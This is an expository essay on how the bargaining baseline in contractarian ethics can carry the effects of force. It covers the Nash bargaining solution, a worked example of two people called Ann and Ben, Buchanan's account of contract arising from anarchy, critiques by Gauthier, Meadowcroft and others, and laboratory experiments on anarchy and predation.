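# Non-coercive starting points for bargaining in contractarian ethics

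## What is a bargaining baseline, and why does it matter if force shaped it?

Contractarianism is a family of moral and political theories which hold that rules bind people because those people would agree to them for reasons of their own. In the version that descends from Thomas Hobbes, the parties are mainly self-interested, and the agreement is a bargain in which each gives up some freedom to harm the others in return for the benefits of peace and cooperation. What a party can get from a bargain depends partly on what that party has without one. For example, a worker with savings can hold out for a better wage than a worker with none. A contractarian theory therefore needs a baseline, which is the situation it assumes the parties would be in if they failed to agree.

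The economist James Buchanan, the philosopher David Gauthier and the economist and game theorist Ken Binmore each built a contractarian theory on a different baseline. They disagree about how far a baseline may reflect the effects of force. If one party is richer before the agreement because it robbed the other, a bargain that starts there will produce rules that preserve some of the robber's gains. This raises the question of whether a theory should prevent that, and the harder question of whether it can do so without assuming the morality it sets out to derive.

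### The bargaining problem

The formal tool comes from *The Bargaining Problem*, in which the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked how much two rational people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way and prefer different ways. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) presents the modern version of the problem, which consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set S contains every pair of payoffs the two could reach by agreement. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) gives the payoffs they receive if they reach no agreement. Any point in S requires both parties' consent, but either can bring about d alone by refusing. The cooperative surplus is what an agreement adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs.

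A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one point of S for each such problem. The Nash bargaining solution selects the point (x, y) that maximises the product of the two gains,

(x − d₁) × (y − d₂),

among the points that leave neither party below the disagreement payoff.

Multiplying gains looks arbitrary, but Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

- The parties do not settle on one outcome when another would be better for both.
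- If the problem is symmetrical between them, so is the solution.
- The units in which each person's utility happens to be measured make no difference.
- If some options that the parties would not have chosen anyway disappear, the choice stays the same.

To prove this, we choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). The feasible set is convex because a lottery between two agreements also counts as an agreement. So no feasible pair can sum to more than 2. If one did, some mixture of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical one whose edge is the line x + y = 2. In the larger set, the first two conditions select (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only unchosen options, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

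Economists have disputed the fourth condition most. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different conditions, and their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained. An egalitarian rule equalises the gains, which assumes that one person's gains can be compared with another's. These rules can give different results. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. When the country is more averse to risk, the Nash solution sets the tariff at one third, and the other two rules set it at about 0.38.

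### Ann and Ben

A constructed example sets such differences aside. Ann and Ben each have 6 units of effort, and each unit makes one good, so each can make 6 goods alone. If they live in peace, they can also run a joint project that yields 6 more goods, for a total of 18. Ann fights better than Ben. Each cares only about how many goods he or she ends up with, and values each additional good equally.

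Now take three situations they might be in without an agreement. In the first they fight, spend effort on theft and defence, and end up with 4 goods for Ann and 2 for Ben, figures that come out of a simple model of anarchy in Buchanan's manner. In the second each leaves the other alone. In the third Ann has already conquered Ben and takes most of what he makes, so that she has 8 and he has 1. An equal split of the surplus gives these results:

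| Baseline | Without agreement (Ann, Ben) | Surplus | Division of the 18 (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 4, 2 | 12 | 10, 8 |
| Each left alone | 6, 6 | 6 | 9, 9 |
| Status quo after conquest | 8, 1 | 9 | 12.5, 5.5 |

The Nash formula gives the same numbers. If Ann receives x, Ben receives 18 − x, and the product of their gains over the conflict baseline is (x − 4)(16 − x). That product is zero at x = 4 and x = 16 and peaks halfway between, at x = 10.

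The other rules, except the utilitarian one, give the same division. Ann and Ben could each gain at most 12 over the conflict baseline, and every good that one gives up goes to the other, so the problem is symmetrical. Any rule that treats symmetrical parties alike, wastes nothing and depends only on gains must split the 12 equally. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible. Ann's maximum claim is 16 and Ben's is 14, and at (10, 8) each has conceded 6 out of a possible 12. Economists have also reached the equal split by modelling the haggling itself. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers gives a second justification for it, and adds a third, in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness risks a breakdown. A utilitarian rule, which maximises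 the sum of payoffs, ignores the disagreement point and cannot select a division here, because every division adds up to 18.

So the choice among the standard bargaining solutions doesn't affect the outcome in this example, and the differences in the table come from the baseline alone. Ann's share is always 9 plus half the amount by which her disagreement payoff exceeds Ben's. Lowering Ben's disagreement payoff therefore helps her as much as raising her own by the same amount, and she can benefit from lowering his even when this lowers hers too. If she can credibly commit to an act that would leave her with 1 good fewer and Ben with 3 fewer, the disagreement point moves from (6, 6) to (5, 3) and the settlement moves from (9, 9) to (10, 8), although in equilibrium she never carries out the act.

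Nash's first paper assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations with threats. The threat point is thus another candidate for the baseline, though Gauthier rejects it. It consists of the payoffs the parties would receive if each carried out the threat that most improves its bargaining position.

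The formalism has no safeguard against force. Every rule that Kıbrıs surveys treats two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point as the same problem, however different their histories. Critics of the approach call this property welfarism. Ann's 8 goods count the same whether she grew them or seized them. This is even easier to overlook when payoffs are rescaled so that the disagreement point is zero, which Baumann notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the usual convention. After rescaling, the three rows of the table differ only in how much there is to share, and Ann's head start no longer appears.

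In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (2009) describes the surplus in Gauthier's theory as the benefit of cooperation beyond what people could have produced by individual effort without interaction. For Ann and Ben that is 6, the value of the joint project. From the conflict baseline the surplus is 12, and half of it is what the two save by no longer fighting. Ben shares those savings equally with Ann, although without her there would have been no fight. He still ends up with 8, which is more than he could make alone. After the conquest he ends up with 5.5, which is less than the 6 he would have had if he had never met her. It is still rational for him to sign, because his alternative is 1.

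Even if force did not shape the baseline, it can still shape the result. A weighted version of the Nash solution raises each party's gain to an exponent that represents bargaining power. If Ann's weight is twice Ben's, the neutral baseline (6, 6) gives (10, 8), the same division that the conflict baseline gives with equal weights. Someone who saw only the final division could not tell which baseline had been used. So it matters where the weights come from. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, shows that in Rubinstein's model they reflect patience, and the party who minds delay more has less power. If Ben is impatient because Ann once took his stores, force still affects the division through the weights.

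### What contractarians want from the bargain

A bargaining solution can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on or as a prescription for what an arbitrator should recommend. Binmore takes the first reading and says that the Nash solution "has no merit as an ethical concept", because in his view ethical decisions require comparing different people's utilities, which Nash's conditions rule out. The reading affects which baseline is correct. For a prediction, the disagreement point is whatever would really happen if talks failed, and replacing it with something more decent would make the prediction wrong. Someone who wants to justify rules has more freedom to choose the baseline but must defend the choice.

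Contractarians aim to show that even people who do not care about each other would have reason to accept moral or political constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces this approach to Hobbes and contrasts it with contractualism, which descends from Immanuel Kant and has John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon as its modern representatives. Contractualists begin from the idea that people owe one another justification and build it into the terms of the agreement, whereas contractarians try to do without it.

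If contractarians use moral rules to correct the baseline, it becomes unclear what the agreement contributes, since the important morality came before it. If they leave the baseline as it is, the outcome may reflect what Rawls called "threat advantage". The encyclopedia describes two ways to avoid this dilemma. Contractarians can argue that a fair starting point follows from rationality itself, or that it is strategically advantageous, perhaps because people will not keep bargains that began unfairly. Neither argument is secure. John Thrasher has argued that the assumption of symmetry between the parties is a substantive constraint that contractarians are not entitled to, while Johanna Thoma has defended its use.

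The prudential case for banning violence during the negotiation is simple. A party who signs at gunpoint is no better placed than before, so the agreement gives nobody any security. But this argument covers only force used during the negotiation. Ann may put her weapons away, negotiate politely and still collect 12.5 goods because of the earlier conquest.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls instead has the parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own talents, wealth or place in society. He wanted to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls lists power, wealth and native endowments among the things that should not decide the terms. The theory still has a baseline, which the Stanford Encyclopedia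 of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) identifies as "generalized egoism", a condition in which everyone pursues only their own interests. But this baseline gives nobody leverage, because nobody knows how they personally would fare in it.

If Ann and Ben are behind such a veil and each assumes an even chance of turning out to be either person, the conflict baseline is worth an expected 3 goods to each of them and the conquest baseline 4.5, so neither has an advantage. Every division of the 18 goods has an expected value of 9 to each, so someone indifferent to risk would accept any of them, while someone who dislikes risk would choose (9, 9). Skill at fighting, which changed the shares in the table, doesn't affect this choice.

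Contractarians do not simply adopt the veil, because it leaves them with a problem once it lifts. Ann then knows that she fights well, and she may ask why she should honour terms she would have accepted only while ignorant of that. A contractualist can reply that fairness requires it, but a contractarian has to find a reason in the interests she actually has. Gauthier's parties therefore know who they are and what they own, which is why so much in his theory depends on how they came to own it. The division between the two camps is not perfectly neat, since Binmore also places the bargainers behind a veil. His veil hides which of two people each will turn out to be, but he keeps the existing state of affairs as the point to which they return if they fail to agree.

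### Why coercion needs a baseline of its own

The usual definitions of coercion themselves rely on a baseline, so a theory cannot settle all this just by declaring that the starting point must be free of coercion. In *Coercion*, Kiener separates physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from the kind that works on the will, usually through threats. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline against which to judge "worse" and "better." The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern discussion, considered two: what would normally be expected to happen, and what morality requires to happen.

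A proposal can be compared with what would normally happen or with what morality requires. Both baselines make a robber's demand for money at gunpoint a threat, since people neither expect to be shot nor deserve to be. The baselines give different results in Nozick's best-known case, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics have objected both to how Nozick drew the two baselines and to letting the recipient's preference decide between them.

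Ann and Ben are in much the same position after the conquest. Ann proposes the joint project on terms of 12.5 to 5.5, and if Ben refuses, they stay at (8, 1). Whether he gains from accepting depends on the point of comparison. He gains 4.5 goods relative to (8, 1), but relative to (6, 6) he loses half a good if he accepts and 5 if he refuses.

Neither of Nozick's baselines is much use to a contractarian. If the baseline is the expected course of events, it includes the conquest once the conquest has lasted long enough to seem normal. The moral baseline excludes the conquest, but only by assuming that Ann had no right to conquer Ben, and the bargain was supposed to produce rights of that kind. Comparison with how things stood before also fails. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were,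 but he has made them a poorer offer without threatening anybody.

The same difficulty arises in the current debate over markets. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a May 2026 paper, criticises the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition, arguing that the definition has a moral judgment built into it. The paper also rejects the opposite view, which goes back to the legal economist Robert Hale, that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to exclude others. It points out that, by that reasoning, a person who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it.

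Some philosophers avoid baselines when defining coercion. Scott Anderson, as Kiener reports, defines it as the use of a large difference in power to constrain what another person can do, and on that definition Ann clearly coerces Ben. David Zimmerman keeps a baseline for threats but holds that an offer also coerces if the person making it actively prevents the other from being better off, like an employer who offers a badly paid job while blocking the applicant from looking elsewhere. Ann fits this description fairly well. But these accounts only help us judge whether someone was coerced, while a bargaining theory needs two numbers for what each party would have without an agreement. Even someone certain that Ben is coerced still has to decide what he would have had otherwise.

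Of the three authors, only Gauthier tries to remove all the effects of force from the starting point. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both the threat point, which the game theorist John Harsanyi had used, and the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, which Gauthier attributes to Buchanan. He starts instead from a position in which nobody has bettered themselves by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. For Ann and Ben, that position is (6, 6). As a result, Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?*, people bring rights to the bargain in Gauthier's theory, whereas in Buchanan's theory rights come out of it.

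Buchanan and Binmore start from different baselines because they have different aims. Buchanan starts from the outcome of conflict, here (4, 2), because the contract is meant to explain how people could leave that condition, and even a party who does well in it has to gain from leaving. Binmore starts from the existing state of affairs because real people negotiating a change to their society begin from where they are. That state may be peaceful and roughly equal, but it may also be (8, 1), and Binmore's approach takes it as given in either case. The encyclopedia's survey of the social contract groups Buchanan with Binmore as someone who starts from current rules. This fairly describes Buchanan's approach to reforming a society that already has laws, but his account of how there could be any laws at all starts earlier, with two people and nothing to stop them from fighting.

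## How does Buchanan derive a social contract from anarchy?

James Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, asks how law and property could arise among self-interested people who have neither. He answers mainly in the fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, which starts from the work of his colleague Winston Bush. Bush organised weekly workshops on the theory of anarchy in 1972 and published *Individual Welfare in Anarchy* that year. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, describe it as a mathematical model in which people can either respect each other's property or prey on it. They devote so much to predation that each ends up worse off, and once fighting has produced a settled distribution, each can gain by agreeing on rules. Bush and Lawrence Mayer published an extension of the model in 1974.

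Buchanan allows the parties to be unequal because he thinks a theory of freedom built on natural equality is easy to refute by pointing out that people differ. If even unequal people would agree to a system of legal rights, the case for such a system is stronger. He claims only that his results should hold if people are very unequal, not that they are. His earlier book with Gordon Tullock, *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), had made the parties equal in one respect by assuming that nobody could tell how the rules would later affect them personally.

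### Two islands, then one

Buchanan begins with two people on separate islands. Each works until the extra goods are no longer worth the effort, and the result depends on that person's tastes, abilities and surroundings. There is no law, and neither person needs any. Buchanan avoids describing the two by what they own, because a list of possessions would presuppose the rights he wants to explain.

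He then puts both people on the same island. They now draw on the same natural resources, so each gets less for the same effort. Each can also take what the other has stored, and may gain more this way than by producing more. Anyone who stores food therefore has to hide or guard it. The person who is better at producing food may not be better at stealing or defending it.

In the chapter's first diagram, one axis shows the effort that A spends on theft and defence, and the other shows B's. At the origin, neither fights and each keeps what he makes. Buchanan supposes that A gets ten bananas there for six units of work and B gets twelve for five. Neither would stay at the origin, since each could gain by raiding a peaceful neighbour. A's reaction curve shows the level of fighting that serves him best for each level that B chooses, and B has a similar curve. The curves cross at point E, where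 neither person can do better by changing only his own behaviour. The natural distribution is what each person ends up with at E.

Buchanan argues that nobody can reach E by agreement, because until the struggle settles nobody has a secure fallback from which to negotiate. Once it has settled, each person can predict fairly well what he will end up with. This predictability resembles property, but nobody has property rights. If B leaves A's grain alone, he does so because he would lose more than he gained by taking it, and he has accepted no duty to respect A's claim to it.

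### Ann and Ben at war

The conflict payoffs of 4 and 2 for Ann and Ben come from a small model of this kind. Ann spends a of her 6 units of effort on fighting and Ben spends b of his. The remaining effort makes 12 − a − b goods. All of these goods are open to seizure, which is a strong simplification. Each unit of Ann's fighting counts for four of Ben's, so her share of the goods is

4a / (4a + b),

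and Ben gets the rest. If neither fights, each keeps 6. But if Ben spends nothing on fighting and Ann spends 1 unit, she takes all 11 goods, so peace without an agreement does not last.

Suppose that Ben spends 4. Ann then ends up with

4a(8 − a) / (4a + 4) = a(8 − a) / (a + 1).

The slope of this expression has the same sign as (2 − a)(4 + a), so her payoff rises until a = 2 and falls after that. She would have 3.5 goods at 1 unit, 4 at 2 units, and 3.75 at 3 units.

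Now suppose that Ann spends 2. Ben ends up with

b(10 − b) / (8 + b),

and the slope has the same sign as (4 − b)(20 + b), so his best choice is b = 4. At 3 units or at 5 he would have about 1.9 goods, and at 4 he has 2.

So a = 2 and b = 4 is the only pair of efforts that are best replies to each other. Fighting uses up 6 units of effort, and 6 goods remain. Ann's share is 8/12, which gives her 4 goods and Ben 2. Ann is four times as skilled as Ben but ends up with only twice as much, because he fights twice as hard.

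Ann spends 4 units on production and ends up with 4 goods, while Ben spends 2 and ends up with 2. On balance, neither holds anything the other made, and in the model this is true however large Ann's advantage is. Someone trying to undo the effects of force would therefore have no stolen goods to return. Yet Ben has 4 fewer goods than he would have if Ann left him alone, and Ann has 2 fewer than she would have if he left her alone.

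All this assumes that people steal whenever it pays. Buchanan says he is agnostic about this and adds in a note that if something in human nature inhibits theft, E and the origin coincide. Ann and Ben's natural distribution would then be (6, 6), the same as Gauthier's baseline. The evidence that people steal whenever it pays was thin in 1972. Powell and Stringham recount that Thomas Hogarty, a contributor to the workshops, supported the assumption with three cases: brown rats, the boys in *Lord of the Flies* and a prison camp in the American Civil War. Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan and the Economics of Anarchy* quotes Buchanan as saying in 2004 that the group had been too ready to believe that its assumptions about behaviour had an empirical basis. Economists have since tested such assumptions in the laboratory.

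### The disarmament contract

At E, Ann and Ben would each gain if both fought less. If they halve their fighting, to 1 and 2 units, Ann's share stays at two thirds, but there are now 9 goods to divide, so she gets 6 and he gets 3. But neither has a reason to cut back alone, and each has a reason to cheat. If Ann goes back to 2 units while Ben keeps his promise, she gets 6.4 and he gets 1.6.

Buchanan calls the first agreement the "first leap out of the anarchistic jungle", and it covers only behaviour. Ben promises to fight less in return for the same promise from Ann, but he does not concede that her goods are rightfully hers. Both have still accepted a limit on their freedom of action, so a kind of law now exists.

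Each party is still tempted to cheat. Between two people, the expectation of retaliation may be enough to keep the peace. In a large community, one person's theft has almost no effect on how everyone else behaves, so each member has a reason to cheat and the agreement collapses. The parties therefore appoint an outside enforcer when they make the contract. Buchanan compares the enforcer to a referee whom two boys choose for a game of marbles. The boys agree on the rules and on how many marbles each starts with, and the referee makes sure that they follow the rules. It is not the referee's job to correct the starting shares, even if one boy got his marbles by bullying the other. Similarly, the state in its enforcing role protects rights without deciding what they are. Buchanan also concedes, with Hobbes, that there is no obvious way to restrain the enforcer.

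A limit on fighting still leaves open who owns what. John Locke's answer was that people own what they produce. Ann and Ben could agree on that rule, since (6, 6) is better for both than (4, 2), but they could also agree on many other divisions. For example, if we leave aside their joint project, an equal split of the 6 goods they save by not fighting would give Ann 7 and Ben 5, so Ben would have to give Ann one good he had made. Buchanan sees no fundamental difference between Locke's rule and the alternatives. He thinks the parties may settle on Locke's rule because it is simple and obvious to both, like the conspicuous meeting places in Thomas Schelling's work on coordination.

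### Paying the party who gains from theft

Sometimes the parties can't agree to Locke's rule. In the chapter's second diagram, A produces easily and B produces badly. B lives better by stealing from A than by working, and the example assumes that A doesn't find it worthwhile to resist. B will therefore reject any contract under which each simply keeps his own product. A can still get B's agreement by first transferring some goods or productive resources to him, with property rights beginning only after the transfer. B then does better by working than he did by stealing, and A is also better off because he loses less through the transfer than he did through theft.

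A change to the model shows how large the payment can be. Suppose Ann now needs four units of effort to make one good, while Ben still needs one. If they left each other alone, she would have 1.5 goods and he would have 6. In anarchy, each spends 3 units on fighting. This leaves 3.75 goods, of which Ann takes four fifths, so she has 3 and Ben has 0.75. Her 3 goods are twice what she would have if they left each other alone. To get her to sign, Ben must give her at least 1.5 of his 6 goods, and he would gain from any payment below 5.25. If they split the gain from peace equally, she ends up with about 4.9 goods and he keeps about 2.6.

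This is in effect protection money. Buchanan describes it as a redistribution that may have to precede any property claims, and he notes that it can take other forms. Someone who does well in anarchy might sign a contract that promises public goods funded by progressive income taxes. This is a self-interested argument for some redistribution, but the amount depends on how much harm the recipient could do. Someone who can neither produce nor fight has almost nothing in anarchy and would accept almost any terms. Moral scruples can also weaken a person's bargaining position. Buchanan points out that a person may prefer anarchy to Locke's rule because the other party is too scrupulous to steal, in which case the scrupulous party has to pay.

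### The slave contract

So far both parties have kept their independence. But Buchanan allows that, if people differ enough, the strong may be able to kill the weak, or may prefer to let them work and seize most of what they make. The disarmament contract may then be "something similar to the slave contract", in which the weak agree to work for the strong and, in return, may keep somewhat more than bare subsistence.

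The conquest of Ben fits this description. It leaves Ann with 8 goods and Ben with 1, a total of 9, although their 12 units of effort could make 12 goods. Suppose the other 3 units go into Ann's guarding and Ben's resistance. If Ben promises to work without a guard and they split the 3 extra goods equally, Ann has 9.5 and Ben has 2.5, so both have a reason to sign.

The same reasoning applies to later agreements. If Ann then frees Ben so that they can run the joint project as partners, they produce 6 more goods. Splitting these equally leaves Ann with 12.5 and Ben with 5.5. Ben gains from both the slave contract and the partnership, but after each one Ann is still 7 goods ahead, as she was after the conquest.

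Buchanan admits that this is a "somewhat tortuous" way to interpret slavery. He includes it because he wants his framework to cover every institution, including the worst. Meadowcroft (2023) reports in *Exchanges with and without the sword* that Buchanan later denied that slavery is a voluntary agreement and wrote that it plainly violates elementary norms of fairness. But he continued to analyse it as a bargain between very unequal parties.

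### Judging inherited rules

In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan asks why people would comply with rules they inherited, since almost nobody alive has signed a social contract. He answers that they compare their position under the existing rules with what they could expect if everyone negotiated a new contract now. He calls the range of terms a person could reasonably expect "renegotiation expectations". People whose position falls within that range are more likely to respect the rules. If many people fall outside it, more of them break the law, and the community has to spend more on enforcement or change the terms.

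In Buchanan's numerical example, A has 10 units in anarchy and B has 2. They disarm and each gains 5, which leaves A with 15 and B with 7. Years later, A comes to believe that each would end up with about 6 if order broke down. B would now lose only 1 unit by overturning the settlement, while A would lose 9. To make his position more secure, A accepts a change that leaves him with 13 and B with 9. B might have demanded more, since splitting the gains equally from a starting point of 6 each would give both of them 11.

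For Buchanan, the natural distribution still matters long after anarchy has ended, because it determines what a new contract would look like. He uses this to explain why the heirs of large fortunes sometimes call for social justice. Inherited land and shares would be hard to keep in a struggle, so their owners may have an interest in giving some of them up. People whose income comes from their own general abilities have less to fear, since they would still have those abilities in anarchy.

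The test can count against the results of conquest in the case of Ann and Ben. Suppose the law now gives Ann 12.5 and Ben 5.5, but a return to anarchy would give them 4 and 2. A new contract that split the gains equally would give them 10 and 8, so Ben now has much less than he could expect from renegotiation. The result changes if Ann is strong enough to conquer Ben again. The distribution under conquest is then the natural one, and a new contract would still give Ben 5.5.

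Even if the existing rules fail the test, Ben cannot replace them on his own. Buchanan holds that people must evaluate the status quo as if it were a legitimate contract, whatever its history, and that basic rights should change only by agreement. Ann may agree to reform out of fear. If refusing risks a lasting collapse into anarchy, where she would have 4, she does better to accept a certain 10 once she thinks the chance of collapse is above about 29 percent. If she controls the government and feels safe, she will refuse. Buchanan acknowledges that a determined government can maintain almost any set of rights, and that it then serves the people those rights favour. He expects such a regime to become unstable, but he gives nobody the authority to overrule Ann before that happens.

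### Does the theory ratify force?

Meadowcroft collects the arguments of several critics who object that Buchanan turns the results of violence into rights. The political theorist Carole Pateman argued that a contract between unequal parties produces a society of masters and slaves. Norman Barry complained that the theory lets slavery pass for freedom and theft create a title to property. Roger Congleton, one of Buchanan's co-authors, observed that if even slavery is compatible with the theory, it is hard to see how any society could count as illegitimate.

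Congleton's conclusion is too strong, since rules can fail the test of renegotiation expectations. But they fail it because the people they disadvantage could get more in a new struggle, so Ben's claim against Ann grows if he learns to fight and shrinks if he falls ill. People left completely helpless by a conquest have no claim under this test, although they have suffered the most from force.

Buchanan replies that he is explaining how rights could arise, not praising the result. "We start from here," he writes in the preface, and he denies that this is a defence of the status quo. He points out that anyone who proposes a change has to begin with the existing rules, and he asks who would have the right to impose different ones.

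The reply works for the account of how contracts arise. We can say that Ben has a reason to accept slavery after a conquest without approving of what Ann did. The reply works less well for the rule that reform needs the consent of those who hold rights, because that rule tells people what they ought to do. Meadowcroft applies the rule to the abolition of slavery. Slave owners hold rights in the existing system, so the rule seems to require their consent. Buchanan allowed reformers to override "unreasonable" people who block a change that would benefit everyone, but a slave owner who would lose by abolition is not unreasonable in that sense. Buchanan never discussed this implication.

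In practice, getting consent would usually mean paying compensation. Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery in its territories in 1833, and Meadowcroft notes that this may have avoided a conflict like the American Civil War. Avoiding war is a serious reason to buy out the beneficiaries of an injustice, but someone can accept that reason without thinking that the owners had any right to refuse.

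### A right of exit

Meadowcroft proposes adding to Buchanan's theory a right to leave any arrangement one finds intolerable. The idea comes from Chandran Kukathas and Robert Nozick, who both imagined a free society as many different communities that people can leave. Under this proposal, an exchange is voluntary if the parties would stay even if they were able to walk away. If only force keeps one of them there, as in slavery, the exchange is coerced, and abolition doesn't need the master's consent.

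Gauthier had remarked that slaves would leave if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards, as part of his argument that such contracts will not be kept. Buchanan replied in 1988 that the coercion belongs to the anarchy before the contract. He argued that we could call the contract itself coercive only if there were a feasible alternative to compare it with. An independent life was never feasible for the slave with a potential master nearby, even if that master had captured him.

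Ben's case shows why this reply matters. Under the slave contract he has 2.5 goods. If he can leave but Ann may recapture him, he goes back to having 1, so he would stay and the contract would pass the test. If Ann has to let him go and leave him in peace, he can make 6 goods alone, so he would leave and the contract would fail. The right of exit therefore separates slavery from genuine agreement only if it includes protection from the former master. But Ann has never agreed to give Ben that protection, and Buchanan rejects any right that exists before agreement.

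Meadowcroft thinks that Buchanan's view of human beings can supply the missing right of exit. Buchanan believed that people can choose what kind of person to become, and that they create and respect rights in everyday life without formal law, for example when they stand in a queue. He also wrote that a thief who takes a wallet in Central Park coerces the victim. Meadowcroft concludes that putting someone in chains must also be a violation, whatever the formal rights are. However, Buchanan called the theft coercive because everyone, including the thief, accepts that the wallet belongs to the victim. People make the slave contract in the natural distribution, where this mutual recognition is missing, and Ann does not accept that Ben's labour belongs to him. The right of exit is therefore better understood as a moral addition to Buchanan's theory than as part of it.

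Adding a right to leave would also matter outside cases of slavery. Buchanan noted that citizens of a democracy can't easily escape the taxes that a majority imposes, and he called these citizens "slaves without masters". The right may do little for people with nowhere to go, and Meadowcroft leaves open whether other communities have to admit those who leave and whether outsiders have to rescue those who can't. The right that frees Ben from slavery would also change the transfer case. When Ann is a poor producer, Ben gives her goods because she can raid him. If each may withdraw and live undisturbed, she can no longer raid him, and her alternative to an agreement falls from 3 goods to 1.5. Ben then has no reason to give her anything in exchange for peace, and she loses the only claim that Buchanan's theory gave her to a share of what he makes.

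## What happens when people are put in a state of nature in the laboratory?

Buchanan's theory assumes that fighting settles into a natural distribution people can predict, and that they will then agree to fight less. Economists have tested both assumptions in experiments where participants can steal from each other and no one enforces property rights. These experiments can't show which baseline is just. If a group makes peace on terms that preserve the gains from theft, we learn only that its members preferred peace, as Ben did after the conquest.

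### Six people and no police

In *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson (2008) studied eight groups of six people. A quiz determined how many units each person started with, from 19 for the lowest score to 29 for the highest. Units earned money for their owner if left alone, but the owner could also convert them into offence, to take units from others, or into defence. Every five minutes the experimenters polled the group on an unenforced pact not to take from one another.

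Powell and Wilson measured efficiency by the share of units that were earning money. Without fighting, efficiency would have been 100%, but it averaged 42.9% and ranged from 13.7% to 70.6%. Only one of the 31 polls passed unanimously, and fighting resumed 13 seconds later.

The pact was close to Buchanan's disarmament contract but had no enforcer, and its quick collapse fits his view that the parties need one. The failed polls are harder to interpret. Because the pact wasn't binding, people gave up nothing by voting yes, and those who voted no may have disliked the terms or expected the others to cheat.

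Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, used the same starting units in twelve 40-minute sessions and added a chat room. An attacker with o units of offence succeeded against a target with d units of defence with probability

o / (o + d),

so a single unit of offence always succeeded against someone undefended. In six of the sessions people could also form groups that shared their defence and could pool their offence. This was a test of Robert Nozick's idea that people in anarchy would form protective associations, one of which would eventually absorb or defeat the rest.

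Allowing people to form groups did not raise efficiency, which averaged 27.7% in sessions with groups and 35.1% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In one session all six people joined the same group and went on robbing each other as much as before. Smith and colleagues suspect that groups encouraged people to think in terms of "us" and "them". Participants used "they" and "them" about ten times per session when groups were possible and about twice otherwise. This is weak evidence, because people whom the software has sorted into coloured teams have more reason to use those words.

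The averages also hide large differences between sessions. In the sessions without groups, efficiency reached 60.6% and 88.2% in two but stayed between 11.6% and 21.8% in the other four, even though the rules and starting units were identical and everyone could see everyone else's holdings throughout. Someone about to join one of these sessions could not have predicted what she would end up with. Buchanan can reply that he only expects people to predict their position once the struggle has settled, and the four sessions that never became peaceful did end up with similar efficiency. But efficiency only measures how much is lost to fighting, and a bargainer needs to know how much of the remainder each person will hold.

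Four of the twelve groups reached complete peace, and in each of them somebody kept urging the others to stop. Persuasion failed in another session, where most participants wanted a truce but one stayed silent and kept taking, and the rest never managed to make an agreement without him. Buchanan expected agreements to break down in large communities, but here a single holdout prevented one in a group of six.

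### Predators, producers and an enforcer

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) gave people fewer choices so the researchers could calculate what self-interested players should do. Ten students played 30 rounds. In each round, a player chose to be a producer or a predator (neutrally labelled "Type B" and "Type A"). Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence.

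The theory predicts seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70% of their time on defence. In that case, a predator earns 60 cents per round and would earn 57 cents as a producer. A producer earns 41 cents and would earn 38 cents as a predator, so no one gains by switching. The ten players together earn about $5.40 per round. If they all produced and spent no time on defence, they would earn $60 in the model.

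In three other sessions, an eleventh player set the level of defence for all producers before the rest chose their roles. At 80% defence, predation is no longer profitable, so all ten should produce and earn $1.20 each.

| | Predators out of ten: predicted | Predators: last ten rounds | Time on defence: predicted | Time on defence: last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 7 | slightly above 7 | 70% | 56% |
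| Enforcer | 0 | 0.6 | 80% | 79% |

Without an enforcer, two of the three groups moved towards the prediction. In the third, producers spent only 29% of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, and twice in the session all ten players chose predation, leaving nothing to steal. Having an enforcer nearly eliminated predation, but keeping the peace took a lot of defence. Enforcers sometimes lowered defence to 70% in the hope that everyone would go on producing, but no group reached a peace without defence.

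So anarchy can be fairly predictable when people have few options. But Duffy and Kim gave the enforcer the same earnings as a producer and no power to take anything, so the problem of restraining the enforcer, which Buchanan could not solve, did not arise. They also appointed the enforcer at random, so the sessions do not show whether people in anarchy would agree to have one.

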